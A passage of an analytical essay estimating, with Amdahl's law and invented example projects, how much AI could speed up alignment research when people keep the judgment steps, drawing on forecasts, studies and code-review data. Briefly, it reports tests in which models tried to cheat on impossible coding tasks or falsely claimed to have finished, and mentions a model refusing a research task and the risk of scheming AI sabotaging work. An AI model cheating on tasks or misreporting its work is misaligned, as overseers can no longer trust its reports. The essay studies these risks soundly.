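A commenter on the post agreed that researchers waste a ridiculous amount of time, but doubted that AI could easily take over the wasted part. The commenter had already made their own experiments quick to run and analyse, and would rather improve the software further than hand the work to agents. If many researchers can do this, the benefit of AI depends on how inefficient they were before. Suppose better scripts had already cut the flattery project's execution from 700 hours to 400. The 300 hours of judgment would then be 43% of the project, and AI could make it at most 2.3 times faster. This lower limit on the speedup would not make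 the research slower, because the project would take at least 300 hours with or without the better scripts.

### Differences between research areas

If the share can shift this much within one project, it probably varies even more between areas. One forecaster spent about a week estimating which areas of AI research would be the first to become ten times faster. The forecaster scored five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research (work that makes AI more powerful) from 1 to 10 on each of seven factors, where a higher score means AI can speed the area up more easily. The scores combine the forecaster's judgments with ratings by several AI models.

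The highest weights, 2.5 each, went to feedback quality and to whether labour rather than computing power limits progress in the area. Whether the work is engineering rather than insight got 1.5, and task length got 1. Companies' incentive to automate the area (0.5), the risk that a scheming AI would sabotage the work (0.4) and the amount of available data (0.2) got low weights.

Safety research averaged 5.21 and capabilities research 6.45. Feedback accounts for the largest part of the gap. Researchers who make training more efficient can see a number improve, and their area scored 9.12 on feedback, while no safety area scored above 4.38. Within safety, tests for dangerous capabilities scored highest overall, at 5.93, followed by AI control, which looks for ways to use AI safely even if it is misaligned, at 5.78. Both involve a lot of engineering. Interpretability scored 5.53, and scalable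 oversight, the supervision of AI on work that people struggle to check, scored 4.76.

Alignment theory came last of the ten, at 4.04, and even that score is too high. Theory needs hardly any computing power, so it got a perfect 10 for being held back by labour. That factor has a weight of 2.5 and supplies 72% of theory's total. But being held back by labour only helps if AI can do the labour, and theory scored 1.38 on feedback and 1.5 on engineering. Without the labour factor, theory would score 1.6, while safety research as a whole would average 4.0 and capabilities research 7.3.

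The forecaster warns that the results are sensitive to the weights and that both the weights and the scores are very uncertain. More capable AI might also speed up all the areas at nearly the same time, which would make the order unimportant. The model leaves out how far work can be done in parallel, what happens when AI automates only part of it, and whether researchers would move between areas. It also leaves out human bottlenecks in the research process, which is the most serious omission for human-directed assistance. The scores only rank the areas, so nobody can convert a score of 5.21 into a speedup or a value of h. They do give some reason to expect a larger human share in theoretical work than in experimental work, because poor feedback and reliance on insight both leave more for people to judge.

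### How precisely the share has to be known

Two other hypothetical projects also take 1,000 hours each. In the experiment-heavy one, researchers run an established test for deception on many models. They spend only 100 hours on judgment because the question and the measure of success are mostly settled. In the theory-heavy one, researchers try to work out what it would mean for an AI to share a person's goals. They spend 700 hours on judgment, mostly deciding which definitions are worth pursuing and whether an argument captures what they care about. The other 300 hours go to reading, routine derivations and drafting. These shares are invented, like the flattery project's. The last two columns show what happens if someone has put 50 hours in the wrong category.

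| Project | Judgment hours | Speedup if execution is 10 times faster | Ceiling | Ceiling with 50 more hours of judgment | Ceiling with 50 fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment-heavy | 100 | 5.3 | 10 | 6.7 | 20 |
| Flattery | 300 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 4 |
| Theory-heavy | 700 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

The error hardly matters for theory-heavy work. The project can't become even twice as fast unless judgment gets faster or AI takes some of it over, and a better survey wouldn't change that. For experiment-heavy work, the same 50 hours make the difference between a ceiling of 7 and one of 20. A small change in h moves the ceiling by roughly that change divided by h², so one percentage point changes it by about 1 when h is 0.1 but only about 0.02 when h is 0.7.

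Uncertainty about h affects the speedup less while execution still takes time, so a precise estimate of h becomes more useful as the tools improve. If AI makes execution ten times faster, the experiment-heavy project speeds up by a factor of 4.3 with 150 hours of judgment and by a factor of 6.9 with 50.

Fifty hours is 5% of a 1,000-hour project. Munson told respondents that rough estimates were sufficient, and people who can't say whether an hour of debugging was coding or thinking are unlikely to give much better ones. Estimates this rough could probably distinguish theory-heavy from experiment-heavy research, but they couldn't establish whether experiment-heavy research has room for a tenfold speedup.

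## How far AI can speed up the judgment steps themselves

The calculations so far leave the flattery project with 300 hours of judgment, however good the AI is. If AI suggests definitions of flattery or looks for holes in an interpretation, researchers may reach their own decisions sooner. With judgment j times faster, the general form of Amdahl's law gives

S = 1 / (h/j + (1 − h)/s)

with a ceiling of j/h. Anything that doubles the speed of judgment doubles the ceiling.

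With execution ten times faster, the flattery project takes 370 hours. Doubling the speed of judgment saves another 150 hours, which raises the speedup from 2.7 to 4.5. Making execution instant would save only 70 hours, which researchers could also save by judging 1.3 times faster. Once coding agents make execution this fast, a modest improvement in how quickly people judge can save more time than any further improvement in the agents.

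To find the judgment speedup that a given S requires, solve for j:

j = h / (1/S − (1 − h)/s)

For a tenfold speedup of the flattery project, j has to be 3 if execution is instant and about 3.9 if execution is 30 times faster. The other two invented projects need very different values:

| Project | Speedup if execution is 10 times faster | The same, with judgment twice as fast | j needed for a tenfold speedup (execution 30 times faster) | j needed for a tenfold speedup (instant execution) |
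|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment-heavy (h = 0.1) | 5.3 | 7.1 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Flattery (h = 0.3) | 2.7 | 4.5 | 3.9 | 3 |
| Theory-heavy (h = 0.7) | 1.4 | 2.6 | 7.8 | 7 |

These values of j are averages over all the judgment hours, so a large speedup in one step can still leave j low. If AI made framing the flattery project ten times faster but didn't speed up interpretation or evaluation, judgment would still take 210 hours, and j would be only 1.4.

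### Africa's four categories

Africa's forecast of March 2026 gives different answers for different kinds of alignment work. Africa expects AI to automate a task sooner if people can check the output cheaply, the task is well specified, feedback comes quickly, plenty of training data exists and the work draws on few fields. Sorting alignment work this way gives four categories:

- Specified execution includes implementing a method from a paper or running an experiment with fixed settings. Africa expected AI to automate most such tasks almost fully within 6 to 12 months.
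- Open-ended technical work includes designing a new test for sycophancy or working out what a feature inside a neural network represents. AI was improving quickly here, partly because trying many things can stand in for intuition in machine learning. Africa expected theory to lag.
- Formalization means turning a vague concern into a precise question. One example is defining deceptive alignment, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' goals, precisely enough that researchers could trust a test for it.
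- Strategic judgment covers which research directions are worth pursuing and how far the evidence as a whole shows that a model can be trusted.

Africa expected AI to speed up formalization by a factor of about 2, with no big change within 18 months. An AI can propose 20 ways to formalize a concern, but someone still has to decide whether any of them captures what people were worried about. Africa admits that the quantitative evidence is thin and doesn't derive the factor of 2. That figure would follow if researchers spent half their time thinking of candidates and half choosing among them, and AI made the first half instant.

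Africa expected AI to help with strategic judgment only at the margins, because these decisions combine technical, philosophical and institutional knowledge. The main evidence was that people who predicted AI would automate experiments didn't make the same prediction about strategy. Some optimists argued instead that strategic judgment might be unnecessary, because researchers could establish that a model is safe by combining independent lines of evidence. If they are right, some of the hours spent on judgment would no longer be needed.

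In the flattery project, framing is formalization, and evaluating the work and deciding what to do next is mostly strategic judgment. Interpreting the results is closer to open-ended technical work, for which Africa gives no speedup estimate. Framing would fall from 100 hours to 50, and strategic judgment would stay near 100. Even if interpretation took no time, about 150 hours of judgment would remain, so the project could be at most 6.7 times faster. If interpretation became twice as fast, the limit would be 5 times. If Africa is right, AI can't make this project ten times faster before about September 2027 while people still make the judgments, even with perfect coding agents.

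Africa lists developments that could overturn the forecast. One is a better way to check claims about alignment, such as a tool that quickly turns a formalization into testable predictions. Another is a sudden jump in general reasoning, if it turns out that an AI can replace research taste with enough search.

### What models have done since March 2026

Progress has been fastest on open-ended technical work. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested experimental judgment separately from coding. A human expert or an AI model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight AI research tasks. On the other seven, it used computing time about 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each task (95% confidence interval roughly 1.2 to 4.3). The efficiency of the leading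 models had doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration.

But every task came with a problem to solve and a quick, reliable score, and much alignment research has neither. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score from two models on four of the tasks, each model's efficiency fell by about half. With so few tasks, neither drop was statistically significant, and no human experts attempted this version. Models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. In the strongest human runs, the experts first measured how much scores varied by chance and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

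The figure of 2.3 can't be used as j because it compares AI with people who were not allowed AI help in designing or interpreting experiments, and it includes computing time. It doesn't measure how much sooner the experts would have reached a decision with AI advice.

The Anthropic agents that fixed known alignment failures also did open-ended technical work. According to *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, five agents at a time worked on the same failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent ranked a few candidate methods, then wrote up and tested its top choice, and a shared leaderboard showed which methods worked. The agents didn't have to formalize the problem, because they already had benchmarks to improve on.

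Results are weaker when AI has to find the research question. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes agents that chose their own questions and produced five finished papers from them. AI reviewers rated the papers acceptable or borderline for a workshop but not good enough for a main conference, and scored them low on novelty and generality. Nobody calibrated these reviewers against human decisions, but the study still identifies formulating important questions as the skill such agents most need to improve.

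*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI research proposals, based on literature up to 2025, with what researchers in the same four areas published in 2026. Taken together, the proposals covered the tasks and methods that researchers took up, but they rarely included the concrete approaches. The ideas that no human paper shared did worst when experts reviewed them without knowing who had written them, which is evidence against the possibility that researchers had overlooked good ideas. These results suggest that AI can name a direction more easily than it can turn one into a workable project, which is roughly where Africa put the difficulty.

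Strategic judgment is hard to test because there is no answer key. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) ask models to choose between a direction that a paper's authors recommended and a plausible alternative from a similar paper. They record how often a model agrees with the recommendation but don't assume that it was right.

What companies delegate to AI is indirect evidence of how far it can speed up the judgment steps. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, cites a risk assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which found no evidence that any of four leading developers relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. That assessment, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), covers the month up to 16 March, so it describes the period when Africa was writing and can't show whether anything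 has changed since.

The forecast of little change in formalization and strategic judgment has therefore held for about its first seven months, though mostly because nobody has shown otherwise. These studies cover AI research in general and do not measure how long people take to make judgments with AI help. AI has improved quickly enough at open-ended technical work that the researchers studying flattery might already interpret some results much faster, at least where a clear score exists.

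### The dispute over AI 2027

The forecasts behind the *AI 2027* scenario include much larger speedups than Africa's. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, estimate how much faster AI software would improve with AI help than without it at several milestones:

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Speedup of AI software progress |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Matches the best human coder on AI research tasks, 30 times faster and in many copies | 5 |
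| Superhuman AI researcher | Does the same for the whole job of the best human researcher | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Is vastly better at AI research than the best human | 250 |

In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast relies heavily on intuitive judgment.

The forum post *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* argues that such speedups are possible only if AI accelerates nearly every part of the work. AI development includes cleaning data, designing tests, managing training runs and many other activities, some of which will be harder to automate than others. The post's author later gave a numerical example with 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the workload. If AI provides little help with 10 of them, at least 1% of the work is barely accelerated, so progress can be at most 100 times faster.

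The commenters who replied accepted the arithmetic but rejected the premise that the 10 activities would stay slow. If AI is only as good as people at those activities but does them 30 times faster, the ceiling j/h rises from 100 to 3,000 (with j = 30 and h = 0.01). One commenter compared this to copying the 1,000 best mathematicians and running the copies 1,000 times faster. Mathematics also involves many different activities, but the copies could do them all, so no slow activity would limit the speedup.

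The critic answered that even a huge number of fast AI systems may not help much if they choose experiments poorly, and people might still have to choose. Greenblatt replied that the forecast's definitions rule this out at the later milestones. A superhuman AI researcher has to be at least as good as people at whatever activity would otherwise limit the research, so an AI that still needs people to choose its experiments hasn't reached the milestone. They then disagreed about how long it would take to build such an AI.

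The critic conceded that the argument from Amdahl's law had rested mainly on a misunderstanding of the milestones, and no longer expected slow activities to limit progress after each one. But because the milestones demanded more than the critic had thought, they might also take longer to reach. The critic still found the highest speedups hard to believe, and admitted that this could be a failure of intuition. The most important question now was how quickly AI would improve at messy tasks where success is hard to check.

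Kokotajlo and Lifland also argue that if AI chose much more valuable experiments, progress could more than double even if coding and running experiments takes half of researchers' time and never gets faster. The critic objected that AI development has too many parts for this to work in general. This gain comes from better judgment, which j doesn't measure because it only counts hours. The gain could be large. The median estimate from eight current and former researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind was that a company would progress 3.25 times faster if everyone chose experiments as well as its best people rather than its median ones. Human researchers could get some of this benefit by taking good advice from AI while still making the decisions themselves.

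### What this means when people keep the judgment

Greenblatt's reply doesn't apply to human-directed research, because it relies on AI taking over the slow activity, and here the slow activity is the judgment that people have kept. To judge 30 times faster, the flattery researchers would have to make in 10 hours the judgments that used to take them 300. So the argument that the critic withdrew still applies here, and the slow activity makes up much more than 1% of the work.

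*Takeoff Forecast* estimates how much research speeds up at the superhuman coder stage, when human scientists manage large teams of agents that carry out their research plans. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that coding becomes about 100 times faster, while thinking about results, choosing the next experiment and waiting for runs to finish do not speed up much. They combine guesses about several gains, such as giving all the computing power to one team at a time (a factor of 1.5 to 3) and wasting less of it (a factor of 1.2 to 2). This gives a speedup of 5.8 times, with a 90% range of 3.4 to 10, and they settle on 5.

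The figure for the superhuman coder leaves out any help the coder would give with choosing experiments, which would raise it. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* defines a superhuman coder without including the ability to come up with ideas or set priorities, although two of the forecasters expect the first such coder to have at least the research taste of a typical researcher at a leading company. The figure rises from 5 to 25 at the next milestone, where AI also chooses the experiments.

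### When choosing becomes approving

Suppose the flattery researchers have AI agents write 20 definitions of flattery, try each on a few transcripts and recommend one. The researchers still choose the definition, but they may have done very little of the thinking behind the choice.

How much they have done depends largely on how long they spend. The table shows a hypothetical case in which they handle all three judgment tasks the same way while execution is 30 times faster. The pairing of hours with behaviour is invented.

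| What the researchers do | Hours of judgment | j | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work everything out themselves | 300 | 1 | 3.1 |
| Develop AI suggestions in depth | 150 | 2 | 5.8 |
| Compare the options closely enough to reject them all | 77 | 3.9 | 10 |
| Pick from short summaries | 30 | 10 | 19 |
| Approve the AI's favourite | 3 | 100 | 38 |

Researchers can reasonably be said to direct the work if they understand the options well enough to reject the AI's recommendation, or the whole list, for reasons of their own. In that case, j depends on how quickly they can reach that understanding. Without it, they are only approving the work, so the research is effectively automated, and they risk approving flawed work.

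In Kanke's experiment, six models read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed 415 small experiments in sets of five, ranking the experiments within each set before any were run. Other AI agents then attempted all of them. AI judges rated 194 as sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a way that wasn't obvious. Kanke found no evidence that a model's top-ranked experiment was better than the one it had written first.

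So a person who accepts the AI's top-ranked proposal may get a decent experiment but can't count on it being the best one. Someone who wants a less obvious experiment would have to read five or six proposals, on average, to find one of the 73, and would have to recognize it before seeing any results. Asking more agents may not add much variety either. For one of the papers, the four larger models all proposed the same experiment first, whether they worked alone or in teams.

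People can sometimes steer research with very little effort. In trial runs for *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, changing the one or two sentences that set the research area changed the kind of research the agents did. Such sentences take minutes to write, though knowing what to put in them may take years of experience. If researchers already know what they want, j could be high without their giving up control. If they have to work on the problem to find out, they will still need to spend hours on it.

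Bowkis and colleagues compare people's eventual role to that of a funding body. They also list steering a body of research among the tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed, so even people who keep this role may do it badly.

A tenfold speedup of the flattery project leaves about 26 hours for each judgment task that used to take 100. Researchers might manage that and still direct the work if they had good options and a clear way to compare them, though it would take about twice the speedup Africa expects for formalization. The same tenfold speedup of the theory-heavy project would leave them 90 hours for work that used to take 700, most of which they spent deciding which definitions were worth pursuing.

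## The human cost of instructing and checking AI

A researcher who writes her own analysis code doesn't have to explain to anyone what it should do, and by the time it runs she knows roughly how it works. If an AI agent writes it, she spends extra time on explaining and checking. The checking cost c is this new human time as a fraction of the original working time, and it adds a term to the formula:

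S = 1 / (h + c + (1 − h)/s)

Suppose the flattery researchers spend 60 hours instructing agents and checking their work, so that c is 0.06. With execution ten times faster, the project takes 300 hours of judgment, 70 of execution and 60 of instructing and checking, or 430 in total. The speedup falls from 2.7 to 2.3. The ceiling, now 1/(h + c), falls from 3.3 to 2.8.

The same 60 hours matter most in the project with the least judgment:

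| Project | Speedup without checking (execution 10 times faster) | Speedup with 60 hours of checking | Ceiling without checking | Ceiling with 60 hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment-heavy | 5.3 | 4.0 | 10 | 6.3 |
| Flattery | 2.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Theory-heavy | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

With instant execution, the experiment-heavy project could just reach a tenfold speedup. Any time spent checking rules that out unless judgment also gets faster. For the flattery project, a tenfold speedup with execution 30 times faster leaves 77 hours for judgment and checking combined. If checking takes 60 hours, about 17 remain for judgment, so the researchers would have to judge 18 times faster.

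Checking would have to take far longer than this to make AI useless. At an execution speedup of 10, AI saves the flattery researchers 630 hours, so they save time overall as long as instructing and checking it take less than that. If checking takes a modest amount of time, the overall speedup can still be worthwhile, but it is unlikely to be tenfold.

### The novelty bottleneck

Liang offers a model of where these hours come from. He treats a task as a series of E decisions. A fraction of them, ν (the Greek letter nu), are novel, meaning that the agent can't reliably predict what the person would want. Human effort then has four parts:

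- Specification is telling the agent what it can't guess, so it grows with the number of novel decisions, νE.
- Verification is inspecting the output. A larger task produces more output, and any meaningful check has to cover at least some fraction of it.
- Correction is fixing errors before they pile up. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time, so someone has to step in at regular intervals, and a longer task has more intervals.
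- Decomposition is breaking the task into pieces that an agent can handle.

Each part grows in proportion to E, and so does their sum:

H = (ν + verification + correction + decomposition) × E

The coefficient in brackets is the human effort per decision. A better agent lowers it, but the exponent of E stays at 1, so a task twice as large still takes twice the human effort.

Liang simulated four combinations of task and agent, with up to 5,000 decisions each. Specifying a novel decision takes one unit of effort and fixing an error takes two. In three of the combinations, the agent gets 95% of routine decisions and 30% of novel ones right. In the last, a more capable agent gets 99% of routine decisions and 70% of novel ones right, and catches 80% of its own mistakes. The simulation leaves out decomposition. In the table, the total is Liang's simulated result, and the three columns before it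 are averages calculated from his settings.

| Case | Specifying | Checking | Correcting | Total effort per decision | Speedup if an unaided decision costs 1 unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% novel | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.377 | 2.7 |
| 30% novel | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.841 | 1.2 |
| 80% novel | 0.80 | 0.05 | 1.14 | 1.990 | 0.5 |
| 30% novel, more capable agent | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.360 | 2.8 |

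The more capable agent needs almost no correction but still needs just as much specification. A perfect agent that needed no checking would reduce the total to 0.30, a speedup of 3.3. This equals the flattery project's old ceiling because ν has taken the place of h.

The speedups in the last column depend on an assumption that isn't part of the simulation. Later in the paper, Liang sets the effort without an agent at 1.0 per decision. If an unaided decision actually takes two units of effort, because someone has to carry it out as well as make it, every speedup in the table doubles. The speedups also leave out the time the agent takes to run.

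The speedup of 0.5 assumes that people delegate every decision, so it is not a forecast that AI would halve anyone's productivity. People would do better to make the novel decisions themselves, at one unit of effort each, and delegate only the routine ones, which take 0.15 units each to check and correct. Human effort would then fall from 1.99 to 0.83 if 80% of decisions are novel. If 30% are novel, it would fall from 0.84 to about 0.41, raising the speedup from 1.2 to 2.5. This only works if people can tell in advance which decisions the agent will get wrong.

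### How much of the result is built in

Liang calls the proportionality "essentially bookkeeping". If every decision takes a fixed amount of effort and a fixed fraction of decisions need a person, total human effort has to grow in proportion to the task's size. The simulation adds up those same amounts, so its fitted exponents (0.999 to 1.004) confirm the arithmetic but aren't evidence about real research. Whether the result applies to real research depends on whether the model's five assumptions are true.

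Liang assumes that decisions are independent, but one instruction can settle many of them. Once the flattery researchers fix a definition, for example, every later labelling decision follows from it. He accepts that this could reduce specification a lot, though he expects specification to keep growing almost in proportion to the task. He also treats every decision as either novel or routine, although an agent might guess some of them right 70% of the time. Allowing for such guesses changes the coefficient, but the total stays proportional as long as each decision has some chance of needing a person.

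The model also assumes that people know what they want at the start. If they find out along the way, they have to keep reacting to results, which Liang thinks strengthens his case. An agent that pursued its own goals would need no specification, but it would not be doing what people asked.

Machine-checkable results make a bigger difference, though Liang treats them as an exception. In a separate calculation, he assumes that tests catch errors and the agent fixes them by itself. With 30% novel decisions, effort per decision falls from 0.37 when a machine can check nothing to 0.08 when it can check everything. An unaided decision takes one unit of effort, so the speedup rises from 2.7 to 12.5, which is more than tenfold with people still setting the goals.

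Most of that gain comes from an 80% cut in specification, which is hard to reconcile with Liang's own remark that checking an answer doesn't tell anyone what the answer should be. If tests eliminated inspection but didn't reduce specification, effort would be 0.32 and the speedup 3.1. Which figure is closer depends on how fully people can express what they want in the test. For flattery, most of the work of framing the problem is writing that test.

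If an agent learned during the task, the number of decisions a person must specify might no longer grow in proportion to the task's length. Liang considers this the most likely way for his model to fail, although in March 2026 he knew of no system that learned in the required way. Suppose the chance that a decision is novel falls as 1/t, where t is the number of decisions so far. Over 5,000 decisions, a person would have to specify about 9, compared with 1,500 if 30% stayed novel. Someone who still inspects a twentieth of the output, however, has to read twice as much when the task doubles in length, unless the agent's record gives them a reason to inspect less.

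For one project of fixed size, none of this matters much, because only the coefficient affects the speedup. Proportionality matters when researchers respond to fast execution by asking for more of it, as the flattery researchers did when they added 2,000 hours of extra work. If they check the extra work as carefully as the original, spending 60 hours on checking for every 700 hours of work, they spend another 171 hours. With instant execution, the project then takes 531 hours instead of 360, and the speedup falls from 2.8 to 1.9.

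### Why alignment research is expensive to check

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, they check whether a clear metric improved. In normal science, they ask whether a hypothesis fits the data and what new predictions it makes, and experts usually come to agree. He thinks people have a much weaker record of reaching agreement in conceptual research, such as philosophy and futurism.

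The flattery project involves all three kinds. An agent can report a number showing whether the model flatters users less often on a fixed set of prompts. Finding out whether the model has stopped flattering people or has learned to recognize the test is normal science, and takes more experiments and someone to interpret them. Whether the prompts capture what was wrong with flattery is a conceptual question. A researcher could confirm the number in minutes and still spend days on the other two questions.

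Carlsmith believes that AI development has plenty of work aimed at improving a measurable score, while a lot of alignment research looks like normal science and some of it is conceptual. Estimates of checking effort from ordinary software or machine-learning projects are therefore probably too low for alignment research, especially theoretical work.

Bowkis and colleagues have a different worry, which is that people may check the work and still get it wrong. Their concern is with tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One is deciding what a proxy, such as an honesty test, implies about how a model will behave once it is deployed. Another is combining many pieces of evidence into one estimate of whether the next model is safe. People make mistakes on these tasks without AI too, but Bowkis and colleagues give four reasons why the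 mistakes may be harder to find in AI-generated research:

- Training rewards AI for work that people approve of. The errors that survive are the ones reviewers tend to miss.
- AI makes mistakes that people wouldn't. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under study that it is being tested, and a reviewer may not think to look for that.
- Some solutions may rest on arguments that people can't follow.
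- Agents share training data and often the same underlying model, so their errors are more likely to coincide.

The last problem gets worse when people combine results. Ten papers that each provide some evidence that a model is safe make a strong case together, but only if they are independent. If they all rely on the same mistaken theory of how models behave, they provide little more evidence than one paper would, and a reviewer who reads each of them carefully may find nothing wrong. Shared mistakes become harder to find as the number of papers grows, because the papers can be connected in more ways and reviewers are under pressure to read faster.

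These errors can occur even when the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone. For now, many are easy to catch. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. A reviewer who knows the task is impossible will spot both. Such errors are harder to catch in research when the reviewer doesn't know whether the question has an answer.

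The speedup formula misses this kind of failure. The hours researchers spend on errors they find count towards c, but undetected errors add no hours, so careless checking makes the research look faster. In most fields, later work would expose the mistakes, and researchers would spend time dealing with them then. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't rely on this, because the event that exposes a mistake could be the release of a dangerous model. A value of c therefore means little without a standard of reliability, and for some of these tasks it isn't clear that any number of hours would be enough to meet one.

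### What happened to review at one software company

Software companies have already faced more AI output than people can comfortably check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer proposes adding to the shared code. A colleague normally reviews the changes before they are merged.

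The average number of pull requests per active developer rose by a factor of 2.09 in ten months, from 21.2 a month to 44.3. To estimate how much of this was due to AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same over those months. Their main estimate is that AI increased output by a factor of 1.46. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

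The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
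| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

People kept reviewing carefully. The share of pull requests with human comments fell from 39% to 21%, but the total more than tripled, so people commented on about 1.7 times as many as before. This roughly matched the growth in reviewers, and the typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. The rest went to AI reviewers or were approved without comment.

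The pressure came mainly from the number of changes, which tripled, since an individual AI-written change was only somewhat harder to review. He and colleagues found that AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments than other changes by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging. They found no increase in rounds of review, but *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that found an 11.8% increase.

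This apparently did the company no harm. Developers reversed no larger a share of merged changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures would miss slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. An alignment team that let half its results through without comment might also have neither the tests nor the customer complaints that alert a software company when something breaks.

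This study counts reviews, not the hours people spent on them, so it can't be used to calculate a value of c. It does show that a real organization under pressure to produce more limited the time its people spent checking partly by checking less. Some of the measured speedup came from that choice, so a team that kept its old standard of review should expect a smaller speedup.

Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of agent-written pull requests in popular repositories, though maintainers may have looked at some without commenting. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) is closer to alignment work because it covers public code from 224 organizations that develop AI or run AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The median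 gap between these and AI-written pull requests was 8 percentage points, but weighting the results by contributor removed it. Among the contributors with the strongest signs of automation ("fleet operators"), however, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

### Metrics and AI critics

An optimist can answer that people don't have to read everything. They can turn what they care about into a metric and let a machine apply it, as Anthropic's automated researchers did with their benchmarks. Most of the human effort then comes at the start, instead of growing with the amount of work.

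Whether building a metric saves time depends on how much there is to check. If the flattery researchers spent 80 hours building and validating one, they would then need to check only a tenth as much by hand. For the original project, they would spend 86 hours instead of 60. With the 2,000 hours of extras, they would spend 103 hours instead of 231, and the speedup from instant execution would rise from 1.9 to 2.5.

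However, a flawed metric undermines the work that relies on it. Someone who reads a hundred transcripts by hand might notice that the model has switched from praising users to agreeing with them at length, but a metric that counts compliments would record this as an improvement. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to become more serious when agents start to invent metrics as well as optimize them, since mistakes in a metric would carry over to all later research that uses it.

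The other option is to share the checking with AI critics. Under some proposals, such as debate, the effort of checking would no longer grow with the size of the task. In a debate, two AI systems argue over a piece of research until their disagreement comes down to one step, and a person judges only that step. If this worked for alignment research, people could check a long argument about as quickly as a short one, without a proof checker.

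Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing methods can do this for safety assessments. Experts would still disagree on some of the smaller questions, such as how far the results of an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model apply to a real one. And debate breaks a claim into a chain of deductions, while a safety assessment combines many uncertain results that may share the same flaw. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent periodically replace a large body of research with a few new papers that capture its findings, so people have less to read. A second agent would test the new papers by trying to predict the original conclusions from them.

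AI critics also need checking. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 89% of developers said they check whether AI comments on the pull requests they review are valid. The survey did not support the idea that AI review eliminates the problem of volume. When an AI critic reports a flaw, the researcher has something specific to check, but when it reports none, the researcher can't tell whether the work is good or the critic missed a flaw.

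Adding critics helps only if they miss different flaws. If three critics each miss a given flaw 20% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it less than 1% of the time. If they are copies of one model and tend to miss the same flaws, that figure could stay close to 20%, and three favourable reports would make researchers more confident than they should be.

Carlsmith is more hopeful. He would first automate the empirical research, which people can evaluate fairly well, and use it to run a huge number of experiments on evaluation methods, including AI critics. People could then use the methods that worked to evaluate conceptual research. He admits that nobody knows how far this can go, and he finds it hard to believe that such methods would let average crowd workers evaluate new research in string theory.

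If critics cut the flattery project's checking from 60 hours to 20, the speedup with execution ten times faster would rise from 2.3 to 2.6. That gain is small, and the critics may share the agents' mistakes, so the researchers might reasonably prefer to keep reading the work themselves. They have more reason to rely on critics in the experiment-heavy project, where saving the same 40 hours would raise the speedup from 4.0 to 4.8. Critics and metrics are also most likely to be reliable there, because the project's question and measure of success are mostly settled.

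## Whether cheap execution can make up for scarce judgment

Amdahl's law assumes the mix of work stays fixed. Under that assumption, the researchers studying flattery run the same experiments as before, only faster, and still spend 300 hours thinking about them. In practice, people do more of whatever becomes faster to do. If extra experiments can replace some of the thinking, the true ceiling on the speedup is higher than 3.3.

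### Why people change the mix

A researcher might spend 10% of her time searching the literature and stop there because another hour of searching would be worth less than another hour of other work. If AI makes the search 100 times faster, Amdahl's law gives a speedup of only 1.11, because the other 90% of her work takes as long as before. But each search now takes so little time that she should do much more searching, which might save her from running an experiment that someone else has already run. Her real gain is therefore more than 11%, by an amount that depends on how useful the extra searching is.

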